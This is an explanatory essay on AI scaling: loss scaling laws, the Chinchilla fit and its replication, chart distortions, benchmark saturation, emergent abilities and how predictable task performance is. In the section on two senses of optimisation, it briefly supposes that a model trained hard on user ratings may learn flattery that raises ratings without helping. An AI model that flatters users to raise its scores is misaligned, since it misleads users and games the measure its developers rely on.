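# Does intelligence scale smoothly, or do capabilities plateau or degrade under heavy optimisation?

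## What would it mean for intelligence to scale smoothly, level off or get worse?

Scaling, in artificial intelligence, means improving a system by increasing the size of the model, the amount of data it learns from, and the computing power developers use to train and run it. Since about 2020 this has been a main route to better language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. How long it will keep working is disputed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis with contributions from over 100 experts, treats four paths to 2030 as plausible: progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent pace, or accelerates. A further possibility, outside those four, is that pushing a system harder makes it worse.

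### What goes in

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The number of weights is the model's size. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every word or word-piece that might come next. Building a model starts with pre-training, in which the network predicts each successive piece of an enormous body of text and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. That error is usually measured by the loss, which for a single word-piece is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. A 10% chance means a loss of about 2.3, and a 50% chance means about 0.7. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, and it rises with both the size of the model and the amount of data.

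A pre-trained model is good at continuing text, which is a different skill from solving a problem. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the model on whole attempts at a task. A human rater or an automatic check scores each attempt, and training shifts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this well because a computer can check the answer. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) credits RL with many of the most important abilities of current models, including extended reasoning. This stage was small at first. According to the same paper, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pre-training.

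A model can also use more computing power after training, by reasoning for longer before it answers or making more attempts at the same problem. This is called test-time compute. In *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares adding training compute to improving an employee's work through more years of training, and adding test-time compute to improving it by allowing more time for each task.

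Research effort is the remaining input. Researchers use computing power to find algorithms that reach the same performance with less of it. According to Bengio and colleagues, most of what AI companies spend on compute goes to experiments and other research, not final training runs. As an example of what this research can achieve, they note that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of tests. Plotting those two models against training compute alone would show performance rising as compute fell.

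### What comes out

Loss is the cleanest output to measure, but it is the furthest from anything a user wants. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems scored by percentage, are closer to practical use. Some researchers measure task length instead. They time skilled people on a range of tasks, then estimate how long a task, in human time, a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Real-world results, such as working software, scientific findings or revenue, are the hardest to measure, but they are what most people have in mind when they ask whether AI is still improving.

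One of these outputs can improve without the others. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between performance in controlled tests and in practice. They cite an AI agent whose code ran correctly but still needed a good deal of human work on documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. GPT-4.5's loss improved in line with the scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate performance to inputs, but its commercial value apparently did not keep pace, and OpenAI discontinued it.

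### Diminishing returns, plateau, ceiling and degradation

Scaling is smooth when performance changes predictably as an input grows, without jumps or reversals. It can be smooth even if performance changes very little.

Diminishing returns means that each extra unit of input still adds something, but less than the one before. If a system's performance equals the logarithm of its compute, going from 1 unit of compute to 10 improves performance as much as going from 10 to 100, but the second step takes ten times as much additional compute. Returns diminish everywhere on this curve, yet performance rises without limit. So even a proof of diminishing returns doesn't show whether gains will ever stop.

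A plateau is when performance stops rising even though inputs keep growing. The cause may be the method, the test, or a difficulty that takes one large step to overcome. Bengio and colleagues compare stalled progress to the history of passenger aircraft, whose speeds rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots because of practical limitations. Concorde later carried passengers at twice the speed of sound, so 500 knots was not an upper limit.

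A ceiling is a level of performance that a system cannot exceed, however much it gets of a particular input. A different input may still raise performance. For example, a model cannot work out what is in a document it has never seen by reasoning for longer, but it can find out if it is given the document. A system far below its ceiling can also improve for years, so an argument that a ceiling exists is no evidence of a plateau now.

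Degradation means that performance falls as an input, or the strength of optimisation, increases. A system given more of either then performs worse, whereas under diminishing returns, on a plateau or at a ceiling it performs at least as well. Performance may degrade on one task while the average over all tasks rises, and it may recover as the input or optimisation increases further. Diminishing returns do not imply eventual degradation. The logarithm above, for example, rises more and more slowly but never falls.

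People often confuse all of these with a claim about supply. In November 2026 the technology site The Next Web reported on the third edition of AI100, a Stanford University study in which an expert panel assesses the field every five years. The headline described scaling as "running out of road". According to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026), the panel said that new, high-quality data is running short and that compute for the most advanced models costs too much. Both points may be right, but they don't show that ten times more data would fail to help if somebody had it. The panel itself thinks further progress will come from better algorithms, longer reasoning and smaller models, which largely amounts to scaling other inputs.

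### Two senses of "optimisation"

In the usual technical sense, optimisation means training a model by repeatedly adjusting its weights to lower the loss. "Heavy" optimisation then means training with more steps, data and compute.

The other sense concerns how hard somebody pursues a score. Most goals people care about can't be measured directly, so developers use a measurable proxy. Suppose a company wants helpful answers and trains a model on user ratings. Mild pressure to raise the ratings probably makes the answers more helpful, but strong pressure may favour flattery, which raises ratings without making the answers more helpful. This pressure can come from RL, or from generating a thousand answers and keeping the highest-rated one, which involves no training.

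What counts as getting worse depends on whether heavy optimisation means more training or harder pursuit of a proxy. The concern with more training is that the model loses ability. When a proxy is pursued harder, its score may keep rising while what it was meant to measure declines, even though the model may be as able as before. Reinforcement learning (RL) can involve both at once, which is one reason arguments about "over-optimised" models are hard to settle.

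### How the axis changes the shape

Most charts of AI progress have at least one logarithmic axis, on which equal distances represent equal multiplications, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. Three shapes are common. Exponential growth multiplies the output by a fixed factor each time a fixed amount is added to the input, and looks straight when only the vertical axis is logarithmic. A power law multiplies the output by a fixed factor each time the input is multiplied by a fixed factor, and looks straight when both axes are logarithmic. An S-curve starts flat, steepens and flattens again.

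Logarithmic growth is the inverse of exponential growth, and it looks like a straight line when only the horizontal axis is logarithmic. Ord calls these graphs "log-x charts" and warns that they mislead in the opposite direction from the more familiar charts with a logarithmic vertical axis. The familiar kind is used for Moore's law, the repeated doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and its straight line understates exponential growth. OpenAI's charts for its reasoning model o1 are log-x charts, which show accuracy on competition mathematics rising in a straight line against compute. That line overstates the return, because each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the compute.

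Graphs of power laws can also obscure how fast the compute requirement grows. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), also by Ord, gives the example of a well-known OpenAI graph from 2020. Loss falls along a reassuring diagonal, but going by the numbers on the axes, halving it takes about a million times more compute.

Benchmark scores bring a distortion of their own, because no score can go above 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, model the score as

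score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α reflects how widely the problems vary in difficulty. When C equals D, the score is 50%. When the test is far too hard or far too easy for the model, the curve is nearly flat, so even large differences in capability barely change the score.

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Suppose a model first scores 5% on a test, and its underlying skill, measured in log-odds, rises by exactly 1.5 every half-year. Each rise multiplies the odds by about 4.5.

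| Months | Skill (log-odds) | Odds of success | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.94 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 6 | −1.44 | 0.24 | 19% |
| 12 | 0.06 | 1.06 | 51% |
| 18 | 1.56 | 4.7 | 83% |
| 24 | 3.06 | 21 | 96% |

Skill rose by the same amount every half-year, but the scores in the last column, viewed alone, suggest a slow start, a take-off and then a plateau. The next half-year would add about three points. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) gives the general rule that when log-odds grow steadily, a score q changes at a rate proportional to q(1 − q). That product is 0.25 at a score of 50% and about 0.04 at 96%, so the same improvement in skill moves the score more than six times as fast in the middle of the range as near the top.

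Real benchmarks show this pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fits S-curves to the best scores over time on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and finds them levelling off at 94% and 92%. Mistakes in a benchmark can hold scores below 100%, as Ho and colleagues note, so the test itself may cause a plateau this high. The benchmark is then saturated, meaning that it no longer separates one model from another. But scores would also flatten if the models' skill had really stopped growing, and only a harder test can distinguish the two cases.

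### Steady progress from shrinking returns

Charts of capability against time are harder to interpret because the inputs have been growing too. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Bengio and colleagues report that training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold each year. If total resources grew at that rate, Altman's relation would produce a straight line on a chart against time, even though each year's equal gain required five times the resources of the year before.

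Starting from 1 unit, compute reaches 5 units after one year, 25 after two and 125 after three. Its logarithm (to base 10) rises by about 0.7 every year, which makes a straight line against time. But that rise took 4 added units in the first year, 20 in the second and 100 in the third. Steady yearly progress here therefore means that the return on each added unit falls fivefold every year.

If the budget then stops multiplying and instead grows by a constant 100 units a year, the next year adds 0.26 and the year after that adds 0.16. Progress slows abruptly even though the model's response to compute hasn't changed. In a February 2026 comment in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord argues that exponential growth in inputs cannot go on for ever, so gains that depend on it are limited in time. That follows for gains from compute, but better algorithms could soften the slowdown. Even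 poor technical returns may be profitable, as Ord allows that financial returns might grow much faster than the technical measures.

### No agreed scale

Whether intelligence scales smoothly, levels off or gets worse depends on how it is measured, and there is no agreed measure of intelligence as a whole. The best-known formal definition, by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) sets out how they turn this into a sum, Υ(π) = Σ w_μ V_μ^π, where V is how well the agent π does in the environment μ and w is the weight of that environment. The sum assumes that achievements in different environments are comparable, which critics doubt. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) contrasts how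 many numbers somebody can remember with levels of metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking), and there is no obvious way to convert one into the other.

Even if researchers agreed on how to rank systems, they could still disagree about how far apart the systems are. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) classes the type of capability score that Ho and colleagues use as an interval scale, like temperature in Celsius, where the zero is arbitrary but differences are meaningful. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) cites the objection that any order-preserving transformation of such a score fits the test results equally well, though some researchers hold that comparisons of log-odds are meaningful in themselves. The choice of scale matters because, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out, the same growth may show increasing returns on one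 reasonable scale and diminishing returns on another.

Suppose a system fails one task in ten with 10 units of compute, one in a hundred with 100, and one in a thousand with 1,000. Its success rate rises from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, levelling off as it approaches 100%. Its log-odds of success rise by about 2.3 with each tenfold increase in compute, which is logarithmic growth with no limit. The average number of tasks per failure rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000, in exact proportion to compute, with no diminishing returns. The success rate may be the useful measure for someone who reads and corrects the output, but tasks per failure is the useful one for someone who wants to leave the system alone overnight.

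If performance on a task stops rising or falls, it does so on every scale that ranks better performance above worse, so evidence about a single ability can settle whether it has plateaued or degraded. A ceiling also holds on every such scale, provided that better performance is conceivable, but a score of 100% on a test doesn't meet that condition because no higher score is possible. Claims of diminishing returns depend most on the choice of scale because they compare the sizes of gains, so they need a unit that matters for some purpose, such as money, hours of work or failures. When several abilities are combined into one number, even the direction of change can depend on the weights. For example, whether a model that gets better at mathematics and worse at poetry has improved overall depends on how much a buyer values each.

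## How predictably does prediction error fall as models grow?

Loss has improved for longer and more regularly than any other measure of language models. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion weights. The models were transformers, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Loss followed a power law in each of model size, data and training compute, as long as the other inputs weren't limiting it. The trend in compute held over eight orders of magnitude, with no sign of levelling off at the largest amounts tested.

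The gains were steady but small. Doubling the number of weights cut the loss by about 5%, and using a hundred times more compute, optimally allocated, cut it by about 21%. If these laws held indefinitely, loss would fall towards zero, which Kaplan and colleagues knew was impossible because text can't be predicted perfectly. They expected the laws to fail at or before roughly a trillion weights, a trillion tokens (the words or word-pieces a model reads) and a loss of 1.7, though they thought these numbers could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

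### Bigger models or more text

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model must be trained on less text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models and concluded instead that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, each should be about 3.2 times as large. To test this, they built Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text, on the same compute budget as the earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion weights and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests, and the formula behind it is still the usual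 starting point.

Part of the disagreement came from the learning-rate schedule, which sets how quickly adjustments to the weights shrink during training. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs perform worse than they could have and led them to undervalue training on more text. Most of their models were also much smaller than the Chinchilla models. Later studies, reviewed in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), examined their decision to leave the tables that turn tokens into numbers out of their weight counts. The 2025 paper altered the Chinchilla analysis in various ways and found that its advice on splitting a computing budget between model size and training text held up.

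### The formula, with numbers

Hoffmann and colleagues wrote the loss as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the average loss per token, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The second term is the penalty for limited model size, and the third is the penalty for limited training text. A and B set how large each penalty is, and the exponents α and β set how fast it shrinks as N and D grow. With an exponent of 0.3, multiplying N or D by ten roughly halves the corresponding penalty.

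E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited weights and data. If a sentence is equally likely to continue with "tea" or "coffee", the best possible prediction gives each a 50% chance, and the loss is 0.69 whichever comes next. E is the average of this unavoidable loss over all the text.

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights, the size penalty is 406.4 divided by (70 billion to the power 0.34), or 0.083. The data penalty, calculated the same way, is 0.163. They add up to a reducible loss of about 0.25, above a floor of 1.69. Training a model with ten times the weights on ten times the text would take about a hundred times the compute and cut the reducible loss to about 0.12.

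Some of these constants are wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of a published graph and refitted the formula. They got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed that the main cause was their fitting program stopping before it found the best answer. Their paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which added to the error.

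| Constants | Weights and tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 70 billion, 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.247 | 1.94 |
| Published | 700 billion, 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.124 | 1.81 |
| Replication | 70 billion, 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 0.157 | 1.97 |
| Replication | 700 billion, 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.069 | 1.89 |

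With the new constants, a hundredfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss to 44% of its former value, instead of 50%. But there was less reducible loss to begin with, so the drop is 0.09, where the published constants predicted 0.12. The published constants also imply that the shortage of text adds twice as much loss as the shortage of weights, and that the best ratio is about 70 tokens per weight. In the replication, the two shortages add nearly equal amounts of loss and the best ratio is about 20, which is the ratio Chinchilla used and the one the other two methods in the original paper gave.

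These changes are modest in terms of probability. A loss of 1.94 means the model gives the right token a probability of 14.4%, on a geometric average, and a loss of 1.81 means 16.3%. A perfect predictor would average only 18.5% if E, the lowest possible loss, is 1.69, or 16.2% if E is 1.82. The gap between these two estimates of E is as large as the drop in loss that the published formula predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute.

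### Many curves fit the same points

The published constants and the replication's give nearly the same loss for Chinchilla itself, where there were data to fit, but the predictions diverge at larger scales. Because the curve is so flat, a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. The published constants predict that about five times Chinchilla's compute would reach the loss that the replication predicts for a hundred times.

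Correcting the fitting program doesn't remove this problem. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four sets of training runs from the literature and looked for the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves that fit the data at least as well as the curve from the usual procedure. At 300 times the largest compute in each set, those curves differed 14- to 146-fold in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Poor fitting explains some of that spread, since the usual procedure's fits were between 2% and 180% worse than the best achievable. But in an artificial example, two curves that were both within 1% of the best fit still differed about 75-fold.

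The formula itself may also be slightly off. It adds the penalties for size and data as if neither affected the other. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that it makes errors in opposite directions when a model is very large for its data or very small for it, and that raising size and data together helps more than the sum allows. They raised the two penalties, taken together, to a fitted power:

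L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E.

When k is 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. On their own set of runs, the extra constant cut the error in predicting the largest models from 5.2% to 0.7%. On a loss of about 2, an error of 5% is 0.1, which could hide most of the improvement expected from a hundredfold increase in compute. On a second, larger set of runs, the error for the largest models fell only from 2.5% to 2.3%, so the extra constant doesn't always help much.

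Researchers make many such choices, and *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 scaling-law papers, found that they can lead to significantly different conclusions and that papers often don't report them. The advice to scale model size and data about equally has held up under repeated checks, but forecasts of loss at scales hundreds of times larger than the fitted runs are much less reliable.

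### Why would error follow a power law?

A common explanation is that patterns in language vary widely in frequency. A full stop followed by a capital letter is extremely common, while the notation of one branch of chemistry is rare. Suppose a model learns patterns from most to least common, and the kth most common pattern appears with frequency proportional to 1/k^1.3. Each new pattern then reduces the error by less than the one before, because it appears less often. After the model has learned n patterns, the remaining error is the sum of the frequencies of all the others, which is roughly proportional to 1/n^0.3. If the number of patterns learned is proportional to model size, a model with ten times as many weights has about half the remaining error.

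*A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, 2022) mathematically relates the loss to the data's spectrum, which is a list of how much of the variation in the data each independent pattern accounts for. A power law in the spectrum produces a power law in the loss. If the spectrum's power law ends somewhere, performance plateaus there, and the plateau could not be predicted from the straight-line trend before it.

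Explanations of this sort long had trouble predicting an actual exponent. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, derive one for data from two measurements of the text. The first, β (a different quantity from Chinchilla's β), is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens as they get further apart: at a distance of n tokens, its strength is about n^(−β). A model sees this link only through its training text, and with P tokens of text the random noise in the estimate is about P^(−1/2). The link stands out from the noise only up to the distance at which the two are equal, which is

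n* = P^(1/(2β)).

More text therefore lets the model use words further back. The second measurement, γ, is how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the usable context length, n, grows. The uncertainty above the floor falls roughly as n^(−γ). Substituting n* for n gives a reducible loss proportional to P^(−γ/(2β)).

For TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, so the theory predicts an exponent of 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, it predicts 0.141. Transformers trained from scratch on each collection produced learning curves consistent with these predictions, without any constant adjusted to make them fit. The theory succeeded here, but on a small scale. The usable context reached only a few tens of tokens, while commercial models train on trillions of tokens and read contexts of 100,000 or more. The derivation also assumes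 that a model quickly learns to use any context that becomes usable, which held in these tests but doesn't hold for every kind of network.

Other researchers doubt that the data are the cause. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports power laws even for artificial data with no power law built in, such as random walks on graphs. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes that general features of training fix the exponents, chiefly the softmax function, which turns a model's scores into probabilities. On this account, details of data and architecture change only the coefficients, such as A and B. The paper derives an exponent of 1/3 for training time, which also applies to data when a model reads each text once. The replication's data exponent for Chinchilla, 0.366 with a standard error of 0.02, is fairly close. The much lower exponents in Cagnetta and colleagues' experiments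 don't clearly refute the proposal, because data was the only limit in those experiments, whereas more tokens in Chinchilla's runs also meant more training steps.

Mathematical proof lags well behind both camps, and no theorem shows that the trend must continue. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, the rigorous theory of scaling laws extends to shallow networks but not yet to transformers.

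### When the line bends

A power law may hold for a while and then give way to another with a different exponent. In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), Ethan Caballero and colleagues proposed a formula for curves of this kind. With a single bend, the reducible loss at scale x is

b · x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f).

Here b sets the overall level, d is where the bend occurs, and f sets how gradual the bend is. The exponent is c₀ well below d and c₀ + c₁ well above it.

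Suppose the exponent for compute is 0.15 before the bend and 0.05 after it. Someone who uses only data from before the bend to forecast the loss at a thousand times the compute at the bend will expect the reducible loss to fall to 35% of its value at the bend, but it will fall only to 71%. Reaching 35% would take a billion times the compute at the bend. If the bend is sharp, the earlier points show almost no sign of it, so even a perfect fit to them doesn't make the forecast reliable. A bend can also go the other way and make a forecast too pessimistic.

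Some bends appear only because the analyst has not accounted for the floor, E. Kaplan and colleagues' law has no E, so it predicts that each hundredfold increase in compute cuts the total loss by 21%. Under the published Chinchilla formula, a hundredfold increase that ends at a model with a tenth of Chinchilla's weights and data cuts the total by 19%. The next one, which ends at Chinchilla, cuts it by 11%, and the one after that by 6%. Each of these increases halves the reducible part of the loss, but progress appears to slow on a graph of total loss because the floor stays the same.

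Other bends may be real. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight curve in their results and found that lines fitted separately to the smallest, middle and largest runs gave different forecasts, but they left this for later work. In Cagnetta and colleagues' Wikipedia data, the correlation between tokens weakens with distance, at one rate up to about 32 tokens and at another beyond that. If their theory is right, the exponent should change once there is enough training text to make use of the longer distances.

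### Can a better design change the exponent?

Most improvements to training act on the coefficients. For example, an optimiser called Muon cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 1.4 at every scale. A better exponent would eventually save more, because the saving would grow with the compute budget. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, claim that two design changes improve the exponent. One rescales the signal between blocks of layers and adds back the output of an earlier block. The other makes the model deeper partway through training by copying layers that have already been trained.

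The first change cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.12 at 10¹⁸ FLOP and 1.25 at 10²⁰. The two changes together cut it by factors of 1.30 and 1.55. A further run used eight times as much compute as the largest run in the fits and did slightly better than the curve predicted. Chen and colleagues also report matching a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, with about a twentieth of its compute, but they call that figure indicative because the training data differed and the GPT-3 score is an estimate.

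The widening gap is good evidence within the measured range, since it comes from comparing actual runs. The projection to 10²⁵ FLOP, where the saving would reach 2.7, is weaker. It assumes that both designs share the same floor, estimated from the ordinary transformer, and a wrong estimate would change the exponents. When Chen and colleagues trained a modified model with the ordinary transformer's settings, the improvement in the exponent disappeared. That may explain why others missed the effect, but it also means that an apparent difference in exponents can come from tuning one design better than the other. Even the projected saving is small compared with the hundredfold increases that the Chinchilla formula requires.

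Whether the training text changes the exponent is less settled. Cagnetta and colleagues found different exponents for their two collections, and *On the origin of neural scaling laws* finds that the exponent for data falls as the data become more complex. *Neural Scaling Universality* argues that the exponent should stay the same. This matters for anyone hoping to make up for a shortage of text with better text, because a change in the coefficients gives a one-off reduction in the text needed, while a change in the exponent can give a reduction that grows with scale.

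### Reading a smooth curve

A smooth loss curve is a sound basis for planning if it is extrapolated only a moderate distance. Chinchilla was planned from such a curve, and the eightfold extrapolation by Chen and colleagues worked. The curve is also strong evidence of diminishing returns in loss, since under every version of the scaling law, each further multiplication of inputs reduces loss by less. It shows no sign of a plateau so far, but this doesn't rule out a later one.

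With positive constants, the loss predicted by the Chinchilla formula always falls as the number of parameters (N) or training tokens (D) rises. Fitting the formula therefore assumes that degradation doesn't occur, so a smooth curve can't show that more training never does harm.

The floor, E, is specific to one body of text and one way of splitting it into tokens, so the close match between Kaplan and colleagues' 1.7 and Hoffmann and colleagues' 1.69 may be a coincidence. E is also not a limit on intelligence. A predictor that reached it would be formidable, because it would judge how a mathematician's proof is likely to continue as well as the preceding text allows. A model within 0.2 of E could therefore still have much to learn.

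Loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are routine. A fall of 0.1 might come from slightly better predictions on every token, or from large gains on the few that determine whether an argument is right. Kaplan and colleagues warned that a smooth decline in loss might hide abrupt changes in ability, and called for research into whether lower loss leads to better performance on real tasks.

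## Do abilities rise as smoothly as prediction error falls?

Two years after Kaplan and colleagues warned of abrupt changes in ability, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a typical test, models do no better than random guessing up to some size, then score far above chance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which describes the dispute that followed, lists multi-step reasoning, translation from a few examples and specialised coding tasks as emergent abilities.

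If abilities do appear this way, a flat line on a chart is hard to interpret. When five models in a row fail a task, they may have reached a limit, or the sixth may solve it.

### Jumps made by the scoring

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how researchers marked the tests. According to the summary in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they argued that all-or-nothing marking can make steady improvement look like a leap.

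Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, each step succeeds or fails independently, and the model gets credit only if all 20 are right. The chance of success is then the accuracy per step raised to the 20th power.

| Accuracy per step | Loss per step | Average steps right | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.22 | 16 | 1% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 19 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 19.8 | 82% |

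If accuracy per step rises from 80% to 99% across a series of models, the average number of correct steps on a 20-step problem rises from 16 to 19.8. If a problem counts only when every step is correct, and errors are independent, the share of problems solved rises from about 1% to about 82%. A short test exaggerates this jump, because the model with 80% accuracy per step has a better than even chance of scoring zero on 50 such problems.

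The same pattern appears when loss follows an exact power law. Suppose the loss per step halves with every tenfold increase in compute, from 0.4 to 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025. The chance of getting all 20 steps right is e^(−20 × loss), which rises from 0.03% to 2%, 14%, 37% and 61%. Someone who had tested only the first two models would have had almost no basis for predicting the later results.

Schaeffer and his co-authors replotted published results with continuous measures, such as the probability a model gives to the right answer. They found mostly smooth curves, though they allowed that some real discontinuities might exist. A jump still matters even if the choice of measure explains it. Somebody who needs a working program gets little from 18 right steps out of 20, so the leap in the last column is real for that person, but continuous measures give a better chance of predicting it.

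Small trial models show no signal on some benchmarks, so a developer can't use those scores to choose between two sets of training data. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), Allen AI, the institute behind the open model of that name, therefore also uses a continuous measure called bits per byte. This is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. Even Allen AI's smallest trial models showed a usable trend on this measure.

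### Jumps that remain

Changing the measure doesn't smooth every curve. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites work by Rosie Zhao and colleagues in which some breakthroughs stay "stubbornly emergent". *Evidence of Phase Transitions* also reports discontinuities, and it avoids the original objection by using continuous measures of the model's internals instead of accuracy. But its models are small, so it is weak evidence about commercial ones.

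In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues defended emergence on different grounds, arguing that on some tasks a model performs at chance until its pre-training loss falls below a particular value, even when performance is scored on a continuous scale. This fits a pattern that Lourie and colleagues identify from several studies, in which two models with the same pre-training loss tend to do equally well on tasks, even if one has more weights and the other was trained on more text.

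If abilities emerged at a threshold in loss, their emergence would be partly predictable, because loss is predictable. But nobody can measure a threshold before a model has crossed it, and the loss curve is so flat that a small error in estimating the threshold would cause a large error in the predicted compute. Under the replication's version of the Chinchilla formula, reaching a loss of 1.91 takes about three times as much compute as reaching 1.93.

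In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) separate two claims that enthusiasts often treat as one. The weak claim is that prediction error falls as a power law of compute, which an experiment could refute. The strong claim is that new cognitive abilities appear unexpectedly as error falls. They consider the strong claim unfalsifiable as it stands because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. Repeated failures on a task therefore can't count against it, and past surprises are poor grounds for promising a particular new ability.

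### How many tasks are predictable?

Researchers call performance on actual tasks "downstream" performance, because it comes after pre-training. Lourie and colleagues asked how often it follows a curve simple enough to extrapolate. They took 46 tasks from an earlier study, which had trained models of different sizes on several collections of text, and looked at how scores changed as prediction error fell. They counted a task as predictable if its scores closely followed

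y = a · exp(c · x) + b,

where y is the score, x measures the model's prediction error on held-out text, and a, b and c are constants. After the exponential transformation this is a straight line. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, passed.

The other 28 tasks failed in different ways. On some, scores were too noisy to show a clear curve, or showed no trend. On others, scores rose and then fell, or got worse as models improved at prediction. A last group followed an S-curve, which Lourie and colleagues call breakthrough scaling. Tasks in that group do improve with scale, so 39% is the share of tasks on which a forecaster could have drawn the right line in advance, not the share on which scaling helps. Lourie and colleagues give no numerical cut-off for a close fit, so another team might count a few tasks differently.

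Some of the irregularity comes from the experiments rather than the abilities. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research teams had both used. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, one team's scores rose and fell while the other's followed a clean curve. The teams had used different numbers of answer choices, and their setups differed in other details. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one team's results showed no trend because its models differed too little in prediction error. The other team's models covered a wider range, and their results showed a trend.

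The text used to measure prediction error also matters. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on a collection called RedPajama seemed to improve sooner than models trained on another, C4, when the researchers measured prediction error on C4. When they measured it on computer code, the order reversed, even though the models and their task scores were the same.

Bengio and colleagues state that a tenfold increase in training compute tends to bring a predictable improvement across tasks as varied as language understanding, image recognition and code generation. That can still hold alongside these results if it refers to averages over many tasks. For example, models might fail each of a hundred tasks completely below some level of compute and solve it completely above that level. If those levels are spread evenly along a logarithmic axis, the average score rises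 in an almost straight line, even though the score on each task jumps. A forecaster may then correctly predict the general level of next year's model but misjudge whether it can do a particular job.

### What compute still buys

Forecasts of task scores can also be too low. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported projections that raising a training budget from $10 million to $100 million would lift the pass rate of AI-written programs from about 65% to about 75%. A billion-dollar model would reach only about 80%, and a trillion-dollar model 90%. The projections assumed that methods of using the models would stay the same. Record scores had already passed the projected figures when CSET published them, because users had found better ways to apply existing models.

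Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, allow for this by looking at the scores the best models reach at a given level of pre-training compute, after any further training. They collected scores for about 5,000 models from a public leaderboard and tested another 2,400 themselves. All the models were released between 2022 and March 2026 with open weights, which anyone can download and modify.

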